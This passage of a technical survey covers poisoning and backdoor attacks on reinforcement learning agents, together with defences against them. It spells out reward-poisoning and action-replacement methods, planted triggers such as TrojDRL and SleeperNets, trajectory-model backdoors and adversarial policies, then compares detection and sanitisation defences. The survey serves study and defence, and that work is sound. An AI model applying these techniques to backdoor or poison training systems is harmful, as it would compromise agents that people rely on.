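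minimise ‖r − r⁰‖ subject to Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + ε for every state s and every other action a

Here r⁰ is the list of original rewards, r is the altered list, and Q holds the values the learner will compute from the altered log. The margin ε makes the target policy strictly better than any other. The problem is convex, so standard software can find exactly the smallest change to the rewards that makes the attack succeed.

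If the log contains every action in every state at least once, an attack always exists. The attacker can replace each reward with (1 − γ)ε for a target action and −γε for any other. The target action is then worth ε in every state and the other actions are worth 0. This is like relabelling a classifier's whole training set, but the smallest successful attacks change the rewards much less. The table uses the ℓ2 norm to measure both the changes and the original rewards.

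| Task | What the attacker wants | Size of the changes | Size of the original rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with one exit | A different route | 2.64 | 21.61 |
| Grid with two exits | The less profitable exit | 0.38 | 11.09 |
| Simulated vehicle, 400 records | A different destination | 0.73 | 112.94 |

For the vehicle, the attack typically changed rewards of about 5.6 by about 0.04. In the first grid, it raised rewards along the desired route and lowered them along the original one. The changes were larger near the start, where rewards affect more of the agent's return.

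These changes are small, but they may be spread over many records. An attacker who minimises the sum of the changes can concentrate them on fewer records. Ma and colleagues also proved upper and lower bounds on how much the attacker must change the data. If the log grows but keeps the same mix of states and actions, the sum of the changes must grow in proportion.

In the second grid, the attacker's preferred exit gives a larger reward, but the longer walk to it reduces the total return by more than the extra reward.

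### Demonstrations

Poisoning demonstrations is even closer to poisoning a classifier, because behaviour cloning is supervised learning. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) poisoned demonstrations of a simulated racing car by drawing a red square, three pixels wide, in the corner of some frames in which the expert accelerated. They left the expert's actions unchanged. The square acts as a trigger, and the trained policy accelerates when it appears.

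With 5% of the acceleration frames marked, or 2.31% of the dataset, the poisoned policy accelerated in 96% of frames containing the square, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the square it scored 839, almost the same as the clean policy's 841, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the attack. Scores dropped sharply only when more than 70% to 80% of the acceleration frames were marked.

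The poisoning works as it would on a classifier, but the damage depends on when the square appears during the drive. Kalra and colleagues allowed an attacker to show the square 100 times. Showing it at random moments lowered the average score from 833 to 795. Showing it only when the policy was almost certain to take some other action lowered the score to about −4,700, although results varied widely between runs.

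### A two-armed example

A *multi-armed bandit* is a reinforcement learning task with a single state, named after slot machines. The learner repeatedly pulls one of several arms and sees only that arm's payoff. Suppose there are two arms, each paying either 1 or nothing. The attacker's target arm pays 1 with probability 0.2, and the other arm does so with probability 0.8. The attacker sees each payoff before the learner does and can change it.

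The learner uses UCB1, a standard algorithm that pulls the arm with the highest value of

average payoff so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the learner has pulled that arm. The second term favours arms that the learner has rarely tried. If the worse arm's average payoff is Δ below the better one's, UCB1 pulls the worse arm at most about 8 ln T/Δ² times in T rounds, on average.

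The attacker doesn't change the target arm's rewards. Whenever the learner pulls the other arm and receives a 1, the attacker changes it to a 0 with probability 7/8. The other arm's average reward then appears to be 0.1, so the target arm looks better by Δ = 0.1. In a million rounds, the learner pulls the other arm at most about 11,000 times, and the attacker changes 70% of those rewards, or at most about 7,700.

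When a fixed log is split evenly between two arms, each arm's average payoff is calculated from half of the records. To close the gap of 0.6 between the averages, the attacker has to change about 30% of the log, whichever arm's payoffs they change.

| Rounds or records | Payoffs changed online, at most | Share | Records changed in a fixed log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 6,400 | 6.4% | 30,000 | 30% |
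| 1,000,000 | 7,700 | 0.8% | 300,000 | 30% |
| 100,000,000 | 10,300 | 0.01% | 30,000,000 | 30% |

The online attack needs little tampering because once the target arm looks better, the learner pulls it nearly all the time, and the attacker doesn't have to change those payoffs. An attacker who instead made the target arm's average payoff appear to be 0.9 would have to change about 70% of that arm's payoffs, and the learner would be pulling it in nearly every round.

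The attacker can make fewer changes in total by altering the other arm's payoffs more drastically. If the attacker turns every win on that arm into a loss, Δ is 0.2 and the bound falls to about 2,800 pulls and 2,200 changes in a million rounds. But an arm that never wins might look suspicious.

The attack is also easier to detect than its small overall share suggests. The attacker changes under 1% of all payoffs but seven-eighths of the non-target arm's wins. A defender with a trustworthy second record of payoffs could find the tampering by checking a few dozen pulls of that arm. A random sample of all rounds would be less useful because it would mostly contain honest payoffs from the target arm.

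### Attacks on bandits with unknown payoffs

Jun, Ma and colleagues proved in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018) that an attacker can achieve this logarithmic cost without knowing the arms' true averages. Their attacker estimates the averages from the payoffs it sees. Whenever the learner pulls an arm other than the target, the attacker lowers the payoff just enough to keep that arm's average below the target's by a margin that allows for errors in the estimates.

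Researchers attacked ε-greedy, which usually pulls the arm with the best average but sometimes picks one at random, and a version of UCB. In a simulation of 10,000 rounds, ε-greedy pulled the worse of two arms 9,994 times under attack and 6 times without the attack. Over 10 million rounds, UCB pulled the worse arm in all but two rounds under attack and 156 times without it.

The UCB result depends on a large early change, which makes the better arm look so bad that the learner avoids it for a very long time. Jun and colleagues did not limit how far the attacker could lower a payoff, and noted that limited payoffs would need a separate analysis.

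For ε-greedy, the total change to the rewards cannot be much smaller. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) proves that if the learner explores at a rate proportional to 1/t, an attacker must change the rewards by a total of at least order Δ log T, where Δ is the true gap between the arms. Random exploration keeps producing accurate evidence for the better arm, and the attacker has to keep cancelling it out.

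### Longer tasks

In a task with many states, the attacker wants the learner to adopt a whole policy. The bandit argument still applies if false rewards can make every departure from the target policy look worse than following it. A no-regret learner's average shortfall against the best fixed policy goes to zero. If each departure appears to lower the learner's return by at least Δ, and its total shortfall over T episodes is R(T), it can depart at most R(T)/Δ times. For many standard algorithms, R(T) grows roughly as √T, and so does the number of rewards the attacker must change. The attacker therefore needs fewer changes against a more efficient learner.

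The attacker may be unable to change each reward by enough to impose the target policy. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Xuezhou Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies this limit for adaptive attacks, which take account of what the learner has learned so far. In tasks with finitely many states, the attacker can impose the target policy only if the permitted change to any one reward exceeds a critical size.

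An attacker can also change the environment's dynamics, so that an action leads to a different state. Rakhsha and colleagues analysed such attacks in 2020, for an attacker who knows the environment. Unlike attacks with unlimited reward changes, these are guaranteed to work only under certain conditions. They achieve nothing in a bandit, which has only one state. In a task with more states, they can make an action look worse only if the attacker can send the agent to a sufficiently bad state.

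### Replacing the learner's actions

*Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2021) studies an attacker who replaces the learner's actions before they reach the environment. The learner doesn't observe the replacement, so it attributes the result to the action it chose.

In the two-armed example, this attacker cannot make the better arm look worse than the target arm, because redirecting the better arm's pulls to the target arm only makes the two look equal. Adding a third arm with a reward of 0.1 makes the attack possible. The attacker redirects every pull of the better arm to the third arm, so the better arm appears to have a reward of 0.1. By the same bound, this takes about 11,000 redirections in a million rounds.

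The general attack likewise requires that every state have some action worse than the target action, assuming the agent follows the target policy afterwards. The attacker leaves target actions alone and replaces any other choice with the worst action. For any learner with sublinear regret, the number of replacements is also sublinear.

An attacker who doesn't know the environment must first find the worst actions. Liu and Lai designed an attack that replaces each non-target action with the target action most of the time, and with a suspected worst action once in every H times, where H is the number of steps in an episode. The attacker uses the frequent target actions to learn how much reward the target policy earns and the occasional bad ones to test which action is worst.

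In simulation, the attack targeted three standard learners in a ring of ten states with five actions. Over a billion ten-step episodes, the number of replacements grew only logarithmically, and the attack did nearly as well as one that used knowledge of the environment. The theory and the simulation cover only tasks with small, finite sets of states and actions.

### Limits on rewards

Many systems accept rewards only within a fixed range. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this can stop an attack. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, there are tasks and target policies for which changing rewards alone fails, and others for which replacing actions alone fails. (Their attacker may interfere only when the learner departs from the target policy, since interfering at other times would usually make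 the cost grow in proportion to T.)

This can happen in a two-step task. The agent starts at a fork, where the target policy turns left. Turning left gives a reward of 0.1 and leads to room L with probability 0.9 and room R with probability 0.1. Turning right always leads to R. In the second step, the target action gives a reward of 0.1 in L and 1 in R, so turning left is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.29.

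| What the attacker does when the agent turns right | Apparent value of turning right | Does the agent learn to turn left? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a reward of 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 | No |
| Sends the agent left instead | 0.29 | No, the two look equal |
| Sends the agent left and reports a reward of 0 | 0 + 0.19 = 0.19 | Yes |
| Reports a reward of −1, if the system accepts it | −1 + 1 = 0 | Yes |

The first attack fails because the agent still collects the true reward in R. Falsifying that reward as well could work, but the attacker would have to keep doing it throughout training, because an agent following the target policy still enters R in a tenth of episodes.

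Rangi and colleagues proved that the combined attack in the third row works in general, provided that target actions have positive average rewards. The attacker needs no knowledge of the environment. Against learners whose regret grows as √T, the amount of tampering needed also grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. If rewards are unbounded, the attacker can succeed by changing rewards alone, and the tampering needed grows at the same rate. Checking that rewards fall within a plausible range is therefore a useful defence, but not if the attacker also controls the actions.

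### Which environments resist cheap attacks

The learner's assumptions about the task can also make an attack harder. Suppose a learner chooses between a half dose and a full dose of a drug, and assumes that the reward is proportional to the dose. The half dose gives a reward of 0.3 and the full dose gives 0.6. An attacker who falsifies only the full dose's reward can't keep the learner choosing the half dose for long, because every honest reward of 0.3 for the half dose is also evidence that the full dose gives 0.6. In the two-armed example, by contrast, rewards from one arm give no information about the other.

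*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into an exact test for *linear MDPs*. In a linear MDP, each state-action pair has a list of d numbers φ(s,a), called features. The reward at step h of an episode is φ(s,a)·θ_h for some list of weights θ_h, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features. Any MDP with finitely many states and actions is a special case, with one feature for each state-action pair.

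The theorem covers episodes of fixed length and an attacker who knows the environment and changes only rewards. The total change is the sum of the absolute changes to the rewards. An environment is *attackable* for a target policy π† if, for any no-regret learner, some attack with a total change sublinear in T makes the learner follow π† in all but a sublinear number of the T episodes, with high probability once T is large enough. Following π† means matching it in every state that π† can reach.

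To apply the test, one looks for false reward weights θ†_h that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three conditions:

1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s,a) + ε for every other action a
2. φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h
3. ‖θ†_h‖ ≤ √d

The first two conditions apply at every step h and in every state s that π† can reach at that step. Q† is the value calculated from the false rewards. The first condition makes the target action better than the alternatives by at least ε. The second leaves the target action's reward unchanged, so the attacker doesn't have to alter any rewards while the learner takes the target action. The third limits the size of the false weights. Standard software can solve this convex program if the task has finitely many states and actions.

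By the theorem, the environment is attackable if and only if the largest possible ε is positive. In the dosing example, the second condition forces the false weight to equal the true one, so the largest ε is 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.3, and the environment is not attackable.

One half of the proof constructs the attack. If ε is positive, the attacker reports the false rewards only when the learner departs from π†, and a no-regret learner does so a sublinear number of times. The other half considers LSVI-UCB, a standard learner for linear MDPs with no special protection against tampering. If a cheap attack succeeded against it, the values it learned would yield a solution with ε of at least zero, which is impossible if the largest ε is negative. (If the largest ε is exactly zero, the argument considers only false rewards of the form used in the program.)

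"Not attackable" therefore means that at least one no-regret learner resists attacks with small total manipulation, though others may not. The result also applies to a single target policy, so the same environment may be attackable for another. An attacker who doesn't know the environment can sometimes succeed with total manipulation of order T^¾, but the proof needs further assumptions about what the attacker can estimate.

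Realistic tasks are rarely linear, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used a neural network to learn approximately linear versions of three control tasks. The target policies made the HalfCheetah robot run backwards, a car in MountainCar climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum stop at a right angle instead of upright. Because the network's training is partly random, the test classed some versions of the same task as attackable and others as robust. They collected 100 of each kind per task and attacked each one for up to 20,000 episodes.

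| Task | Classed as attackable: learner adopted the target policy | Classed as robust: learner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly, but the attacks targeted the learned linear versions of the tasks, and the theorem does not cover the originals. One task could fall into either class, which also suggests that robustness depends partly on the learner's features. A designer might be able to choose features that make particular attacks harder, but features that let true rewards for one action correct false rewards for another can also spread errors.

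### Altered observations during training

An attacker who can't reach the rewards may be able to alter what the learner sees during training. *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* (Behzadan and Munir, 2017) describes such an attack on DQNs. The attacker uses adversarial examples to steer the learner's choices during training, and so influences the policy it learns.

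A false observation during training can change both the data the learner gathers next and the values it trains on. After training, the same perturbation would affect behaviour only while the attacker kept applying it, except through any lasting changes it caused in the state of the environment.

### Learners that tolerate corruption

Some learning algorithms have guarantees that hold even if an attacker corrupts part of their data. According to Rangi and colleagues, BARBAR-RL has regret of order √T + C², where C is the total corruption of rewards and transitions. If C grows more slowly than √T, the learner's average shortfall still goes to zero, so an attacker needs corruption of at least order √T to take control, compared with a logarithmic amount against UCB. Such algorithms force an attacker to use more corruption, but √T is still a shrinking share of the data, whereas poisoning a log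 requires changing a fixed percentage of it.

Other defences assume that the attacker can tamper with only a random fraction of steps, which greatly weakens the attacker. In the two-armed example, an attacker who couldn't choose the rounds would need to control more than 37.5% of them to make the target arm look better, even if free to set the payoffs in those rounds to 0 or 1. An attacker who can choose the rounds needs only 0.8% of them in a run of a million.

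*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) uses this model to train a learner that resists false rewards. The learner is a transformer that learns *in context*, which means that its weights stay fixed after training and it adapts to a new task by reading a record of its own recent actions and rewards. False rewards can therefore mislead it even after training.

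The transformer trained on 200 tasks at once, each with its own attacker. The attackers learned to reduce the true reward, while the transformer learned to predict the best action from the corrupted record. The table shows results for new five-armed bandits lasting 500 rounds, with 40% of payoffs open to attack. Regret is the total shortfall against always pulling the best arm, and pulling arms at random would give a regret of about 167. Each learner faces attackers trained against that type of learner.

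| Learner | Regret without an attack | Regret under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained against attackers | 13.0 | 24.2 |
| Transformer without that training | 11.5 | 59.4 |
| UCB | 16.0 | 88.1 |
| UCB designed to tolerate corruption | 15.8 | 82.5 |
| Thompson sampling, another standard method | 8.7 | 94.3 |
| Thompson sampling designed to tolerate corruption | 10.2 | 92.5 |

The transformer has an advantage over the other algorithms because only the transformer was trained on many similar tasks, so it can discount payoffs that would be implausible in them. That training requires clean tasks and a source of correct actions. When 30% of those actions were second-best instead, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

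These attackers shifted each arm's payoffs by a fixed amount. Against an attacker that adapted to the learner's past actions, the transformer's regret rose to 88.1, no better than the corruption-tolerant UCB algorithm's 85.1. Training the transformer against adaptive attackers reduced its regret under attack to 37.1, but its regret without an attack was then 21.3.

The advantage was smaller in a grid task with many states and two goals. Under attack, the transformer earned 242 per episode and an ordinary policy-gradient method earned 237, a difference within the margin of error. But the policy-gradient method needed 100 episodes of practice on each new grid, while the transformer adapted within one.

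## How do backdoors in policies differ from backdoors in classifiers?

A backdoor in a classifier links a trigger to a label. Reinforcement learning has no labels, so the attacker has to ensure that a chosen action is rewarded whenever the trigger is present. This is harder because an action's value also depends on what happens afterwards. The trigger can also be something that is never part of a classifier's input, such as an opponent's moves, and activating it once can ruin the rest of an episode.

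### Replacing the label

To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker stamps a small pattern on some training images and changes their labels. The classifier learns that the pattern predicts the new label but still classifies ordinary images correctly. The red square that Kalra and colleagues hid in driving demonstrations worked much like this.

In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) planted backdoors in reinforcement learning agents. At regular intervals during training on six Atari games, their attacker put a 3 × 3 pixel patch in the corner of the latest frame. The attacker then set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and to −1 if it took any other action.

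A stronger attacker also controls the agent's actions during training. It forces the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the rest. It needs the other actions because the training algorithm reinforces an action only if it does better than the agent expected in that state. If every poisoned step earned a reward of +1, the agent would come to expect +1, and the algorithm would stop reinforcing the target action.

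Kiourti and colleagues found that poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training steps (0.025%) was enough to plant a backdoor. With the patch on screen, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle, an ordinary agent shown the patch lasted 723 steps on average before losing a life. The backdoored agents lasted 24 steps if the attacker had controlled their actions during training and 26 if not, roughly the time between two hits of the ball. Without the patch, they lasted 660 and 621 steps, about as long as the ordinary agent's 613.

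The attacker can also reward random actions whenever the patch appears. This untargeted backdoor needed more poisoned steps, but the Breakout agent lasted only 20 steps with the patch on screen.

### Why a fixed reward can fail

Suppose a driving agent earns 1 for every step it stays on the road, and the target action drives it off the road and ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, staying on the road from the next step onwards is worth 10. On a step with the trigger, the attacker pays c for the target action and −c for anything else:

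- leaving the road is worth c
- staying on the road is worth −c + 0.9 × 10 = 9 − c

The agent learns to leave the road only if c is more than 4.5, so rewards of ±1 are not enough. With γ = 0.99, c would have to exceed 49.5.

Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) proved in *SleeperNets* that for any fixed c, there is a task in which a backdoor attack that rewards the target action with c fails. A fixed reward can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour. Once the agent has learned the target action, it gets a bonus at every step with the trigger, so it has a reason to make the task last longer. In their example, a short route and a long route lead to the same finish, which gives a reward of c. If a fraction β of steps carries the trigger, the long route is better when the discount factor γ is greater than 1 − β, or above 0.995 for β = 0.5%. An agent that takes longer than necessary even when the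 trigger is absent may make its owner suspicious.

### Rewards that cancel the future

SleeperNets avoids both problems by making the altered reward depend on the rest of the episode. If the agent takes action a on a step with the trigger and reaches state s′, the attacker sets the reward to

r′ = 1[a = a⁺] − γV(s′)

The first term is 1 for the target action a⁺ and 0 for any other. The second subtracts the discounted value of what follows. In the driving example, staying on the road now earns −9, followed by a future worth 9, for a total of 0. Leaving the road earns 1, so the agent learns to leave the road however long it is.

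The attacker also has to adjust the reward one step earlier. A state with the trigger is now worth at most 1, while the same state without it is worth 10, so the agent might learn to avoid the actions that led to it. The attacker adds the discounted difference, 0.9 × (10 − 1) = 8.1, to the previous reward so that arriving in the state is worth the same with or without the trigger.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that, in the altered task, a policy is optimal in the states with the trigger if and only if it always takes the target action there. They also proved that it is optimal in all the other states if and only if it is optimal in the original task. An algorithm that finds an optimal policy for the altered task will therefore learn the backdoor without performing worse in normal use.

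The proofs assume that the attacker knows the exact value of every state under the current policy, and that observations with the trigger never occur naturally. They don't show how close a neural network gets to the optimum. In practice, the attacker waits for an episode to end and estimates each value from the rewards that followed. It then picks some steps at random, adds the trigger to them and rewrites the rewards before the agent learns from the episode. TrojDRL's attacker must choose each reward during the episode, before it knows what comes next.

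The attacker needs access to the computer on which the agent trains. It reads and rewrites stored observations and rewards, but doesn't need to change any actions or know how the environment works. Because the attack depends on this access, Rathbun and colleagues recommend isolating training systems.

The comparison covers three attacks on agents trained with PPO, with between 0.005% and 0.5% of steps poisoned, depending on the task. Each cell gives the probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present, followed by the agent's return without the trigger as a share of a clean agent's return.

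| Task | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, no control of actions | BadRL, hand-made trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging on a highway | 100% / 99% | 57% / 91% | 0.2% / 100% |
| Steering a robot car past obstacles | 100% / 97% | 87% / 81% | 71% / 84% |
| Car racing | 100% / 97% | 73% / 27% | 44% / 98% |
| Trading Bitcoin | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 39% / 100% |
| Breakout | 100% / 100% | 99.8% / 98% | 99% / 84% |
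| Q*bert | 100% / 100% | 98% / 100% | 47% / 100% |

BadRL poisons the states where the target action would do the most harm. It normally optimises its trigger too, so the comparison understates how effective the attack can be with more access.

The earlier attacks were strongest on the Atari games, where their designers had tested them. The −γV(s′) term in SleeperNets, which cancels the value of expected future rewards, had its clearest effect in car racing. The attack succeeded 22% of the time without the term, 74% with half of it, and 100% with all of it. The term made almost no difference on Breakout and Bitcoin trading. A trader can reverse a bad decision the next day, so the decision has little effect on future rewards for the term to cancel.

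The altered rewards can be very large, like the −9 in a task where the normal reward is 1, and a defender could look for such outliers. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2024) later introduced an attack that keeps the altered rewards within the task's normal range.

### Triggers made of moves

All of these attackers have to alter the agent's observations again after training to show it the trigger. In a two-player game, the opponent can supply the trigger through its own actions. *BACKDOORL* (Wang, Javed and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this on simulated robots that race, block or wrestle each other. The trigger was an opponent that stood still for a while.

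The attacker is a developer who supplies a trained policy. The developer first trains a separate policy to lose as quickly as possible, by reversing the reward and penalizing every step. The developer then records games in which the victim plays to win until the opponent shows the trigger, and plays to lose from then on, and trains a single LSTM to imitate both behaviors. The LSTM's memory lets the policy keep losing after the opponent returns to normal play. Losing quickly is important because that memory fades, and the policy trained to lose needed 12% to 51% fewer steps to fail than a robot that did nothing.

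| Game | Victim's win rate, no trigger | With trigger | With trigger, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (four-legged) | 49.9% | 23.8% | 39.0% |
| Run to Goal (two-legged) | 47.1% | 9.9% | 5.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 49.9% | 17.0% | 23.8% |
| Sumo | 28.1% | 10.9% | 22.5% |

In the two-legged race, most of the games the victim stopped winning ended in ties, and it lost less often than before. A longer pause made the backdoor more reliable but easier to notice. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 28% of games after a five-step pause and none after a pause of 30 steps or more.

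The last column shows the results after Wang and colleagues trained the victims further on 1,000 normal games. The backdoor became weaker in three of the four games, but another 500 passes of training changed little. Their explanation is that normal opponents rarely show the trigger, so the policy gets almost no practice at responding to it properly.

Backdoor triggers can also be events in the world or patterns that unfold over time. *BAFFLE* (2022) describes a backdoor in a traffic-control system that one car triggers by speeding up or slowing down, and another attack that hides its trigger in a series of observations.

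A single trigger can cause lasting harm even when the policy has no memory. *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Bharti, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the normal action gives a reward of 0 at first and 1 at every later step, while the planted action gives 1 immediately and 0 afterwards. With γ = 0.99, one appearance of the trigger reduces the return from 99 to 1. The reward is higher than usual on the step where the trigger appears, so someone watching for a sudden drop in reward would see nothing wrong at that step.

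### Policies that model whole trajectories

Some offline methods do not use the Bellman equation and treat control as a prediction problem. A Decision Transformer takes the most recent states and actions, along with the total reward still to be earned, and predicts the next action. It is trained to match the action in the log, which serves as a label, as in a classifier.

*TrojanTO* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the reward attached to the target action had hardly any effect on backdoors in trajectory optimization models. Success depended on the choice of target action and trigger. In early tests on simulated walking robots, the backdoor worked almost every time if the target action was at the edge of the permitted range. On the Walker2d robot, an action in the middle of the range succeeded only 11% of the time. Changing which three state variables carried the trigger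 cut the success rate on the same robot from 88% to about 1%.

TrojanTO modifies a model after training. The attacker adjusts the weights to bring the model's action close to the target action when the trigger is present, and to keep it close to the original model's action when the trigger is absent. The attacker also optimises the trigger, using an iterated version of FGSM. The attack uses 0.3% of trajectories, compared with the 10% that Dai and colleagues give for BAFFLE, which adds bad trajectories to an offline dataset before training.

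Retraining a large model is expensive, so many users will download one, and a supplier could tamper with it in this way. But the attacker must be able to change the robot's state readings later. Dai and colleagues count an attack as successful if the robot's action on one chosen step is close enough to the target. This criterion doesn't measure how much harm the action caused.

### Classifier defences tried on policies

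Kiourti and colleagues tried two classifier defences on their own backdoored agents. One of them, *activation clustering*, groups training examples by the network's internal activity, assuming that the network labels poisoned examples for a different reason than clean ones. It failed, partly because a clean agent can also choose the same action for several reasons. Even when 10% of the examples carried the patch, the method grouped them with clean ones.

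*Neural Cleanse* searches for a small pattern that pushes every input towards the same output. In Breakout, it recovered something close to the real patch when the backdoor had a target action, but it failed against the untargeted backdoor, which has no single output to search for. Another method, *spectral signatures*, removes unusual training examples and retrains. Kiourti and colleagues pointed out that an agent has no correct labels to retrain on, and that going back to the environment could expose it to more poisoned data.

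They concluded that classifier defences don't carry over, but a larger comparison found more mixed results. *BehaviorGuard* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing defences against the TrojDRL attack. The table gives average scores without the trigger, then with it.

| Defence | Designed for | Breakout | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 445 / 33 | 722 / 114 |
| Neural Cleanse | Classifiers | 253 / 23 | 318 / 397 |
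| FeatureRE | Classifiers | 450 / 31 | 742 / 510 |
| STRIP | Classifiers | 477 / 445 | 707 / 796 |
| Retraining with PPO | Agents | 435 / 309 | 762 / 752 |
| BIRD | Agents | 478 / 404 | 626 / 653 |
| SHINE | Agents | 506 / 571 | 880 / 952 |
| Projection (Bharti and colleagues) | Agents | 212 / 221 | 282 / 429 |
| Drift detector (Yu and colleagues) | Agents | 465 / 518 | 775 / 783 |

Scores varied a lot between episodes, so small differences mean little. STRIP, which looks for inputs whose output stays the same when they are blended with other inputs, restored nearly normal play in both games. This makes sense, since a fixed patch on a game frame is much like a fixed patch on a photograph. Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE try to reconstruct the trigger, but their reconstructions were not accurate enough. Kiourti and colleagues did find a pattern that looks right to a person, but that is evidently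 easier than removing the trigger's effect.

BIRD and SHINE also reconstruct the trigger, but they use the agent's rewards and then fine-tune the policy. Yu and colleagues write that SHINE struggles when the trigger is an opponent's moves, though their own results show little sign of this. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim won 47.2% of games against the trigger with SHINE and 47.8% with their method, compared with 18.3% undefended. An earlier defence for such games, *PolicyCleanse* (2022), looks for opponents' action sequences that make the agent's total reward abnormal, then trains the agent to respond properly to them.

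### Provable sanitisation

Bharti and colleagues' defence comes with a guarantee and needs no retraining. The user runs the suspect policy somewhere no trigger can appear, such as a closed test track, and records its observations. These clean observations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. In Breakout, for instance, some corner pixels may never change. The user keeps the d directions with the most variation and, from then on, projects every observation onto them before passing it to the policy. This removes any trigger that lies entirely in the discarded directions.

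Let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D be the variances of clean observations along the D directions. With high probability, and given enough clean observations, the return falls short of the optimum by at most

L/(1 − γ)² · √(λ_{d+1} + … + λ_D) + ε

The first term is the loss from discarding information, where L limits how fast the policy's action probabilities can change with the observation. The second term is the error from estimating the directions from a sample. Halving ε requires four times as many observations.

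The theorem requires a trusted place to test, a policy that behaves optimally without the trigger, a trigger that stays within the discarded directions, and observations with the trigger that are not too large on average. The bound is also loose. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, no policy's discounted return can exceed 100, but the first term multiplies the square root by 10,000L.

The method did much better in Bharti and colleagues' experiments than the bound suggests. In a version of Boxing where the agent reads 32 bytes of the game's memory, the trigger was a byte the game never uses, and restoring normal play took at most 24 clean observations. Breakout took thousands of observations, and the user had to keep about 20,000 of 28,224 directions. Keeping too few directions removes useful information, but the trigger can get through again if the user keeps too many.

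Yu and colleagues got much worse results from it, as the table shows, with Breakout scores falling by half even without a trigger. They may have given it too few observations, since a sample of n observations can't reveal more than n directions. In their timing test it had ten episodes of at most 2,000 steps each. *ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) uses the same idea to protect policies that control mobile networks, and reports full recovery with as few as eight clean observations.

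The more serious limit is that the defence works only if the trigger lies outside the directions the projection keeps. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes a trigger built from things that normally appear in the environment. This trigger lies within those directions, so the projection doesn't remove it. The same is true of a trigger made of an opponent's moves, since the agent has to see them to play. The paper instead proposes monitoring the policy's network for unusual activity, which can reveal a trigger but doesn't stop the agent from acting on it.

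### Watching what the policy does

Several defences from 2026 work while the policy is in use. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) relies on Monte Carlo planning, which simulates possible futures, and *PolicyGuard* (2026) defends the agent step by step. BehaviorGuard, the most fully documented of them here, ignores the trigger and watches the action probabilities. For each action k it records the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the probability over clean runs. At each step it then computes a drift score,

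½ Σ_k ((p_k − μ_k)/σ_k)²

where p_k is the current probability of action k. If the score stays above a threshold for five steps in a row, the defence starts replacing about half of the agent's actions with the action that was most common at that point in clean runs.

Calibrating BehaviorGuard and running it on 1,000 episodes took 35 minutes, compared with almost seven hours for SHINE. BehaviorGuard also worked better against attacks designed to evade reward-based defences. It recovered all of the performance lost to the attack with bounded rewards, while SHINE recovered 72% and BIRD 64%.

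The defence chooses the replacement action by step number, not by what the agent sees, so it suits a game that unfolds similarly each time better than a car in traffic. Yu and colleagues say that the method may need recalibrating when opponents or policies change, and they have not yet tested it against an attacker who deliberately keeps the drift small. The five-step rule prevents false alarms, but a backdoor that acts on only one critical step is over before the defence responds.

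## Can an opponent defeat a policy merely by how it plays?

An opponent can make a strong policy lose nearly every game by acting in odd but legal ways, without tampering with the policy's sensors, rewards or weights. The opponent doesn't have to play well. In Go, for example, a program that loses to human amateurs beats one that is far stronger than any professional.

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent trained to defeat another policy merely by how it plays. Other attacks alter the victim's observations directly, but Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that real attackers usually can't do this. A pedestrian can step into the road but can't edit pixels in a car's camera image. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival program's market data but can't change anyone else's orders.

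### Turning a game into a single-agent task

In a two-player game, the next state depends on the attacker's action a and the victim's action b. If the victim's policy π_v stays fixed, the attacker can average over the victim's choices:

P̂(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π_v(b|s) P(s′|s,a,b)

If the victim's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP, as with the trained adversaries that alter observations. If the victim has a memory, the state must include the memory's contents. The attacker needs many practice games against the victim but doesn't need its weights. Gleave and colleagues consider a fixed victim realistic because developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it.

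Rock-paper-scissors is a simple case. A victim that plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, breaks even against an opponent who picks at random. But an attacker can treat this victim as a three-armed bandit with average payoffs of 0 for rock, 0.25 for paper and −0.25 for scissors, and so learns to play paper every time.

A policy's *exploitability* is the most that any opponent can gain against it over the result of perfect play, here 0.25 per round. Go has too many positions to calculate exploitability, but a trained attacker's gain is a lower bound.

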